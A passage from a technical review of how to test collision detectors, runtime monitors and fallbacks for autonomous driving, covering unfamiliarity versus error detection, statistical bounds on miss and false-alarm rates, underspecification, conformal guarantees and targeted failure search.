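The tester built all 1,000 variants in the worked example to be unfamiliar, so a perfect detector of unfamiliarity would withhold all of them, including the 80 collisions that the collision detector finds. A perfect detector of errors would withhold only the 20 missed collisions and any false alarms.

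Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that monitors should aim for the second goal, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is accurate enough, wherever those inputs come from. Guérin and colleagues' experiments on standard datasets showed that a very good score for recognising unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that even the training set usually contains examples the model gets wrong.

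Ferreira and colleagues agree that testers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches, but they still want tests on every kind of unfamiliar input that a safety analysis considers likely, because a monitor that catches errors caused by fog may miss those caused by a new type of object. Their survey covers perception systems, such as networks that find pedestrians in images, but the argument applies equally to collision detectors. The survey also gives a reason to be cautious about published results. An earlier study by Ferreira and others found that several methods performed poorly despite good results in their original papers.

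A vehicle has no labels for a situation it has just encountered, so it cannot count its detector's errors there. A monitor trained to recognise the detector's known errors can fail on a new kind of error, much as the detector can fail on a new kind of trajectory. The tester should therefore exclude some types of variant from the training and threshold setting of both the detector and the monitor.

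#### A robot in an unfamiliar building

An early experiment on collision prediction shows that unfamiliarity alone can be a poor guide to which trajectories a detector cannot judge. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) trained a small remote-control car's collision predictor in one building and tested it on 29,138 short movements in another. The predictor took a camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands as input.

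Their method uses a second network to redraw each new image several times in the style of the training images. An unfamiliar floor colour should come back as a familiar one and leave the collision prediction unchanged. An unfamiliar obstacle should come back in different forms, which lead to different predictions. The car asks for help when

average predicted time to collision − β × spread of the predictions < 2 s,

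where a larger β makes it more cautious. With β = 2 and an average of 5 s, the car carries on if the spread is 1 s but asks for help if the spread is 2 s.

The table gives the percentage of crashes averted when the car drives itself for different shares of the time. The single network predicts collisions without estimating its uncertainty, while the ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks.

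| When the car asks for help | 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image looks unfamiliar | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| Single network predicts danger | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Single network combined with unfamiliarity | 81.3 | 62.0 | 7.6 |
| Ensemble predicts danger or disagrees | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble with redrawn images | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

Asking for help at random half of the time would avert about half of the crashes, so the unfamiliarity score was worse than chance, possibly because a plain wall filling the picture just before a crash is easy for the network to model. Adding the score to the single network also made that network perform worse. Redrawing the images helped the ensemble slightly at the first two levels, but not when the car drove itself 90% of the time.

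The new building changed the images and the layout, but the steering commands came from the same range as in training. The test therefore supports the objection to unfamiliarity scores but does not show how well the redrawing method would work on unfamiliar manoeuvres at road speeds.

#### Errors that affect the plan

A model's prediction can also be wrong without making the plan unsafe. For example, if the model predicts that another car will go straight but the car turns away from the ego vehicle's lane, the plan remains safe. An error of the same size may be dangerous if the car turns into the lane. The monitor built by Farid and colleagues is designed to react only to the dangerous kind of error.

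The monitor assigns each possible future a cost, which rises when other road users come close or the time to collision falls. It samples futures from the predictor and raises an alarm if the observed cost is higher than almost all the sampled costs. Suppose it samples 59 futures and raises an alarm only when the observed cost is at least as high as every sampled cost. If an anomaly means a cost in the top 5% of the forecast distribution, the chance of an alarm without an anomaly is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The limits on false alarms and missed anomalies always add up to 100%, so the limit on missed anomalies is 95.2%, and the theory cannot guarantee a low rate for both kinds of error.

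In tests against human labels of harmful prediction errors, the cost monitor had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.693 for a likelihood monitor, which reacted to any movement to which the predictor gave a low probability. On 3,890 forecasts from human driving without collisions, the likelihood monitor flagged 58.5%, while two versions of the cost monitor flagged 5.4% and 6.4%. Ignoring harmless surprises therefore reduced unnecessary alarms. However, the cost monitor has to wait for the unexpected movement to begin, so it may leave less time to react than a monitor that detects an unfamiliar situation beforehand.

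### Checking both the scene and the plan

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) monitors motion planners, which choose the ego vehicle's path. It uses separate scores for unfamiliar scenes and risky decisions. It accepts a plan only if the scene is familiar and the decision looks certain, and otherwise treats the plan as unsafe.

The scene score starts from the planner's internal representation of a scene. A network learns to move points gradually from a simple distribution to the representations of training scenes. Running this process backwards on a new scene estimates how probable that scene is under the training distribution. REDOUBT combines this estimate with the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

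The decision score estimates the chance that the plan will cause an at-fault collision or leave the drivable area. Real violations are rare, so Wang and colleagues create training labels from geometry. They cover the ego vehicle with circles of radius R and give each circle a penalty of e^(R − d) − 1 if its distance d to an obstacle is less than R. Plans whose total penalty exceeds a limit become positive examples.

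They tested four planners on nuPlan, a dataset and simulator with 73 labelled types of scenario. The planners trained on the more common half of these types, and the rest counted as unfamiliar. With traffic that reacted to the ego vehicle, the scene score's average AUROC was 82.1%, compared with 75.7% for the best older method. But the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar scenarios also accepted 61% of unfamiliar ones.

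The collision part of the decision score is closer to the detectors in the previous sections. Its average AUROC was 75.7%. When set to catch 95% of the at-fault collisions, it also flagged 58% of the runs without one. The test mixed familiar and unfamiliar scenarios, so these results don't show how well the detector performed on either kind alone.

Wang and colleagues report that the full system found 90.5% of potentially unsafe scenarios, but they count every unfamiliar scenario as potentially unsafe, even if the planner handled it without a violation. These harmless cases contribute 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points. Familiar scenarios with a violation, which an unfamiliarity score alone would be expected to miss, contribute only 1.2 points. They also give no matching false-alarm rate, which is needed because a system that rejected every plan would find 100%. By the standard that Ferreira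 and colleagues propose, it would be more useful to report how many violations the full system caught and how many safe plans it rejected.

### Testing the fallback

The 11.4% miss rate in the worked example covers only the collisions left to the detector. The other 30 now go to the fallback, and whether the whole system is safer depends on how the fallback handles them.

| Withheld collisions that the fallback fails to prevent | Collisions missed or not prevented, out of 100 |
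|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 8 |
| 6 of 30 | 14 |
| 12 of 30 | 20 |
| 18 of 30 | 26 |

If every alarm from the detector would have prevented the collision it warned of, the monitor does not make the system safer when the fallback fails in 12 of the 30 cases. If the fallback fails in more than 12, the system would be safer without the monitor.

The fallback can also cause collisions. Suppose it is a hard stop, and following traffic hits the ego vehicle in 5% of the 120 withheld cases that were otherwise safe. That adds 6 collisions, so the total would be 14 even if the fallback prevented all 30 original collisions. The monitor then stops being useful once the fallback fails to prevent 6 of the 30.

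McAllister and colleagues assumed that human help would always prevent the crash. This is reasonable for comparing monitors on recorded images, but it leaves the fallback untested. Wang and colleagues suggest a manual takeover as one possible response. If a driver needs 3 s to take control, a car at 25 m/s travels 75 m in that time, so a warning one second before impact would come too late.

A fallback that works on ordinary drives may still fail on the withheld cases, because the monitor selects those for being difficult. The two systems can also fail for the same reason. For example, a wet windscreen that causes errors in the detector will also cause errors in a fallback that depends on the same camera. The tester should run the fallback on the withheld variants, starting when the monitor flags them, with simulated traffic that can react. The test should count the collisions that the fallback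 prevents, fails to prevent and causes.

The number of fallbacks on familiar roads needs a separate test. As with false alarms, even a small share of withheld trajectories adds up to many fallbacks over an hour of driving, and a driver who gets many needless requests may be slow to respond to a necessary one.

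## What does a passed test establish?

A passed test puts an upper limit on the miss rate for the population from which the tester sampled the variants. In the cut-in design, that population is cars cutting in at closing speeds of 20 to 30 m/s, in the proportions that the tester's simulator produced. The limit depends on the number of independent collisions in the test. A pass does not limit the miss rate for other kinds of variant, show why the detector succeeded, or establish whether the vehicle is safe.

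### The miss rates that a clean result rules out

Suppose a detector flags all n collisions in a test. If its true miss rate were p and the collisions were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is roughly 3 divided by n. The table also gives the bound when the detector misses one collision.

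| Independent collisions | Upper bound, none missed | Upper bound, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 31.6% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The first row gives the size of the DAD test in the FLaRA comparison. A detector that misses one collision in five on average could still have got a perfect score on a test that small.

A detector whose miss rate is above the bound has less than a 5% chance of completing the test with no misses, provided the developer did not choose it as the best of several detectors on the same test.

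Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that showing a driving agent's failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε trials. They imagine a company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To justify putting its car on the road, the company would have to test it for at least that many miles. For 95% confidence, it would need 300 million miles without an accident.

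The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If they occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/t. A detector that raised no false alarm in 50 minutes, the length of the drives on which Xiong and colleagues compared alarm rates, could still raise about 3.6 an hour. To show a rate below one per 1,000 hours, a tester would need about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

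A test without collisions, such as the 520 lane changes, puts no limit on the miss rate. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, had a similar problem with a monitor that predicts when a simulated robot arm is about to fail at a task. They altered the colours of the camera images to see whether the monitor still worked, but the robot never failed in 100 attempts, so there were no failures to predict.

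### Three hundred collisions from fifteen scenes

Collisions from one scene are not independent, and the within-scene correlation ρ measures how strongly their results are linked. It is 0 if the result on one variant gives no information about the next, and 1 if the detector always flags all the variants of a scene or none. With N collisions in groups of m, the test carries about as much information as

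N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent collisions. If 300 collisions come from 15 scenes, with 20 in each and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 300/10.5, or about 29. The upper bound after a clean test is then about 10% instead of 1%.

Adding more variants of the same scenes hardly helps. With 200 variants of each scene, the tester would have 3,000 collisions but only as much information as about 30 independent ones would give. Spreading the original 300 collisions over 60 scenes, five to a scene, would be equivalent to having 100 independent collisions and would lower the bound to about 3%.

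The formula comes from the variance of an estimated rate, so it is only approximate for a test with no misses. The tester also cannot estimate the correlation ρ from such a test, because every result is the same, but can get a rough value from an earlier version of the detector that missed some of the collisions. The cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count each of the 15 scenes as one collision, which gives a bound of 18%.

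Dependence between the training and test sets is harder to deal with, because changing the sample size cannot remove it. Mahato and Ren trained their monitor on runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. They tested it on separate runs that began from the same stored positions, with the same objects in the same places. Its AUROC for recognising the moments before a failure was 0.972. When they kept the same starting positions but shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC was 0.689. Mahato and Ren therefore make no claim about new episodes. They recommend holding out whole starting positions, because keeping each run on one side of the split doesn't help if a run on the other side recreates it.

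### A good average with a bad group inside it

Suppose a test has ten equally large groups of variants. The detector misses 2% of collisions in nine of them and 60% in the tenth. Its average miss rate is 7.8%, so it would pass a test that allowed 10%. If the tenth group consists of lorries, and lorries account for 30% of collisions where the vehicle will operate, the miss rate there will be 19.4%.

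Separate results for each group expose this failure but need more data. With 30 collisions in each group and no misses, the bound for any one group is 9.5%. To have 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once, the tester can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.005, which raises each bound to 16.2%.

The worst group can also look bad by chance. If each of ten groups has 30 collisions and a true miss rate of 8%, there is a 60% chance that the detector will miss five or more collisions (at least 17%) in at least one group. A tester who finds a bad group should therefore test the detector on new collisions of the same kind before concluding that it has a particular weakness there.

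Researchers can only report results for groups they have thought of, so some look for groups automatically. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, starts from the idea that a trained model handles most examples with a shared shortcut and fits the exceptions one by one. These individual fits are fragile, so a small fixed change to the inputs flips the model's answer far more often on the exceptions than on other examples. Kumar used this to find and rebalance the exceptions in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

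A developer could try this on training trajectories by slightly changing each gap and speed. An answer can also flip because a trajectory lies close to the line between a contact and a near miss. Comparing only trajectories that are equally close to that line would make the results easier to interpret.

### Why success on one kind of variant may not carry over

Suppose a detector learns the exact limit in the cut-in design and flags gaps below v + v²/10, where v is the closing speed at the moment of the cut-in. It makes no errors on the held-out set, but the other car keeps a constant speed in every case in that set.

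If the other car now brakes gently, at 1 m/s², as it cuts in at a closing speed of 20 m/s, the closing speed reaches 21 m/s before the ego vehicle starts to brake, and then falls by only 4 m/s each second. The gap needed to avoid contact rises from 60 m to about 76 m. The detector misses every collision that starts from a gap between these two values, which is about a fifth of the collisions in this scenario if gaps are evenly spread. The other car's braking was visible during the first second, so a detector that took account of it could have got these cases right. Both detectors would have scored perfectly on the original test.

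D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on familiar data. Which one the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in that seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

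The copies that did best on ordinary images were not reliably better on altered ones, and a copy's result on one kind of alteration did not predict its result on another. All the correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero. If collision detectors behave the same way, a copy that does well on fast cut-ins is no more likely than the other copies to do well on lorries.

A test on retinal photographs more closely resembles the problem of a new dashcam. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The AUROC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly accurate probabilities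 on every familiar camera, but the accuracy of their probabilities clearly differed on the new one.

A test result therefore applies only to the copy the tester examined. If the developer retrains the detector, even on the same data, the new copy needs its own test. RiskMonitor's four models agreed closely on nuScenes, but close agreement on familiar data is no evidence that copies of a detector would also agree in another city.

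Testing several copies on the variants shows whether the training procedure reliably produces a good detector, but all the copies can share a fault. D'Amour and colleagues describe skin photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict cancer in the training images, so training would push any copy to use them, and the copy would then do worse on unmarked skin. A detector trained on Real-Collide could come to rely on the truck windscreens in the same way.

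Changing one feature at a time, as in the near-identical pairs, can show that a detector did not need a suspected shortcut, but the detector may still rely on shortcuts the tester never suspected.

### Does a better familiar score bring a better unfamiliar one?

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives grounds for more optimism. The researchers trained over 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on unfamiliar data, using a scale stretched near 0% and 100%. For many kinds of change in the data, the points lay almost on a straight line. A line accounted for 98.4% of the variation between models on satellite pictures from later years, and 99.6% on a remake of a standard image test. Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more data moved it along the same line.

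If this held for collision detectors, improving the familiar score would usually improve the unfamiliar one too. A developer would still not know how good the unfamiliar score was, because the lines relating the two accuracies lay away from the diagonal where they are equal, and each shift had its own line. Finding the line for a new shift requires testing on labelled examples from that shift, which the developer hoped to avoid.

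Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, where the task is to recognise tumours in tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks on the same data and measured accuracy after each pass through the training set. For nearly every network, versions that were more accurate at the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. The researchers found similar reversals, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets.

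When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions with ten passes of training and plotted all the networks together, the reversal disappeared. Earlier studies could have missed it in the same way. A developer who stops training when the score on familiar validation data is highest may miss an earlier version that does better on unfamiliar trajectories. In the cut-in design, the developer can use the speeds between 15 and 20 m/s to choose between versions.

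*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative. Collision labels are often noisy, as the false collisions from the 0.5 m grid show, and a trajectory includes many numbers that don't affect whether two vehicles touch.

The straight-line relationship between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy may also be partly due to the choice of test sets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks lack the shifts that would make shortcuts harmful. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, find such shifts within the existing test sets. They trained 1,800 models to recognise abnormal chest X-rays and tested them on images from a new hospital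 system. The correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was 0.86 over all the new images. They then used an optimisation procedure to select 55,000 of the new images (77%) on which the correlation was −0.60.

Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models to select the images and another to measure the correlation, because someone who searches long enough can find a subset with almost any property. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had a weak one, so general difficulty does not explain the result. The problem varies a great deal from one dataset to another. In PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the images.

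Other researchers try to estimate a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and finds that they fail when a strong shortcut differs between groups within the data. A developer would particularly need a warning in this case.

All these studies tested image or text classifiers, so they cannot establish whether the same holds for collision detectors. But the two versions of FLaRA tied on Nexar and not on the new datasets, which is at least a reason for caution.

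### Guarantees that need exchangeable data

Conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on the chance of missing a collision, however the detector works. Suppose a tester has 99 collisions that the detector did not train on, and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of their scores. If the next collision comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined ranking of 100. The detector misses the collision only if that score is among the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

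This argument requires the 100 collisions to be exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines this to mean that reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A new collision at 25 m/s is not exchangeable with 99 others at 5 to 15 m/s, because scores at the new speed may cluster at one end of the ranking. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a threshold that misses 5% of familiar collisions misses 26% once every score falls by 1.

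*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) lists gradual drift and correlation over space or time among the ways real data violate exchangeability, and traffic has all of these. The paper develops methods that can handle such data, for example by giving more weight to recent examples, but weighting cannot help with a kind of collision that is missing from the calibration examples.

Even when the condition holds, the 5% is an average over all collisions and over all the sets of 99 the tester might have drawn. A detector could miss half the collisions in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, miss nothing else, and still meet the guarantee. About one tester in 20 would draw a set that leads to a true miss rate above 9%.

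The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. A detector that scored trajectories at random would satisfy it by flagging about 95% of them.

### When a planner chooses among the survivors

Some driving systems generate many candidate paths, discard those a detector flags, and choose the best remaining one. This selection can produce a high collision rate even when the detector's miss rate is low.

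Suppose a planner generates 1,000 candidate trajectories, of which 200 would end in a collision. A detector that misses 1% of colliding candidates lets about two through. If it also flags 5% of the 800 safe candidates, 760 safe ones remain. A planner that picks at random from the remaining 762 would choose a collision about once in 380 decisions.

Planners tend to prefer paths that make good progress rather than pick at random, and a path may make good progress because it passes through a space that another car is about to occupy. If the detector's misses are independent, there is an 87% chance that it misses at least one of the 200 colliding candidates. A planner that always preferred a missed colliding path would choose one in 87% of these decisions, even though the detector works exactly as well as its test suggested.

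To keep this worst case below 1%, the detector could miss no more than about one colliding candidate in 20,000. By the formula for a clean result, establishing that would take about 60,000 independent collisions. The risk is smaller with fewer candidates. If there are ten and two of them collide, the chance that the detector misses at least one is 2%.

Real planners will fall between random choice and the worst case, and a test on candidate paths alone cannot show where. The tester needs to run the detector and planner together and label the paths the planner chooses. A new version of the planner needs a new test because it may choose different paths. The risk of detector errors is greater if the developers train the planner to lower the detector's score, since the planner can then learn to produce paths that the detector misjudges.

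### From the detector to the whole vehicle

An alarm prevents a collision only if it comes early enough and the vehicle responds well. Suppose the detector misses 1% of collisions, raises the alarm too late in 10% of the rest, and the braking fails in 5% of the cases that remain. About 15% of the collisions still happen, most of them after an alarm.

The number of collisions also depends on how often the vehicle gets into danger. With that same 15%, a vehicle that would otherwise collide once every 10,000 miles has about 15 collisions per million miles, and one that would otherwise collide once every million miles has 0.15. American drivers have about two per million miles, so a vehicle with the same detector can be much more dangerous than a human driver or much safer.

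### Searching for the failures

Most random tests are cases that a good system handles easily. Uesato and colleagues show that a learned model can steer testing toward the hard ones. They tested agents that drive a simulated car and counted any contact with a wall as a failure. These agents are not collision detectors, but the method needs only a system that sometimes fails and a simulator that records when it does.

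A good agent fails too rarely to provide many examples, so the team trained a failure predictor on crashes from earlier in the agent's training, when it crashed more often. The predictor estimates the chance of a crash from the shape of the track. To find a crash, the team generated a set of random tracks, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance, and repeated until the agent crashed. The table gives the results for the driving agents.

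| | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a crash (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Time to find a crash | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Runs to estimate the crash rate to within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |

A search for missed collisions could work the same way. The tester would record which simulated collisions earlier versions of the detector missed, train a second model to predict those misses, and use that model to choose new collisions for the test.

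The miss rate in such a search is higher than the rate in the variant population, because the tester chose hard cases. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each case's weight by its probability under ordinary sampling divided by its probability in the search. Suppose fast lorries make up 1% of the collisions in the variant population but half of a targeted test of 1,000 collisions. The detector misses 100 of the 500 lorries and five of the 500 other collisions. The raw miss rate is 10.5%, and the weighted rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.2%. A random sample of 1,000 collisions would have contained about ten fast lorries, too few to measure their miss rate well.

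Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of rerunning situations that had caused failures in training. This often found failures with much less effort than random testing, but it found none for one simulated walking robot that could still fall. The robot had learned to handle those situations but not all similar ones. A collision detector can likewise pass every test drawn from its past mistakes and still fail on similar cases.

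Their search has limits of its own:

- If the final system fails in ways that the earlier versions did not, a predictor trained on the earlier failures has no reason to look there.
- If the predictor gives a real kind of failure too low a probability, a short test will often underestimate the failure rate. Running ordinary random tests alongside the search protects against this, and at worst doubles the cost.
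- The search stays within the situations that the tester's simulator can produce. A search over track shapes will never find a problem with lorries.

A search that finds no missed collisions is encouraging, but it does not bound the miss rate. To calculate a bound, the tester has to know how likely the search was to choose each case and weight the results accordingly.

### What a physical constraint adds

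A constraint built into the detector can extend a test to cases that nobody ran. Suppose a developer builds a cut-in detector whose score can never fall when the gap shrinks or the closing speed rises, all else equal. If it flags a cut-in at 20 m/s with a gap of 59 m, it must also flag every cut-in at that speed or higher with a gap of 59 m or less. If gaps are evenly spread, this one result covers 67% of the collisions at 25 m/s and 49% of those at 30 m/s.

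The constraint does not apply to the other collisions at those speeds, which start from gaps longer than 59 m. The tester still has to try some of these, although one flagged case near the limit at each speed would cover all the shorter gaps. FutureRisk's limits are looser and cover only the required warning time.

A developer also has to choose a constraint that is true. A shorter gap is more dangerous when one car follows another in the same lane, but when two cars cross at a junction, starting closer can let the first car clear the junction before the second arrives. A detector with the wrong constraint would make the same mistake at every speed, and more training data could not correct it.

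Even a correct constraint applies only to the numbers the detector receives, so it cannot make the detector warn about a car the planner has lost track of.
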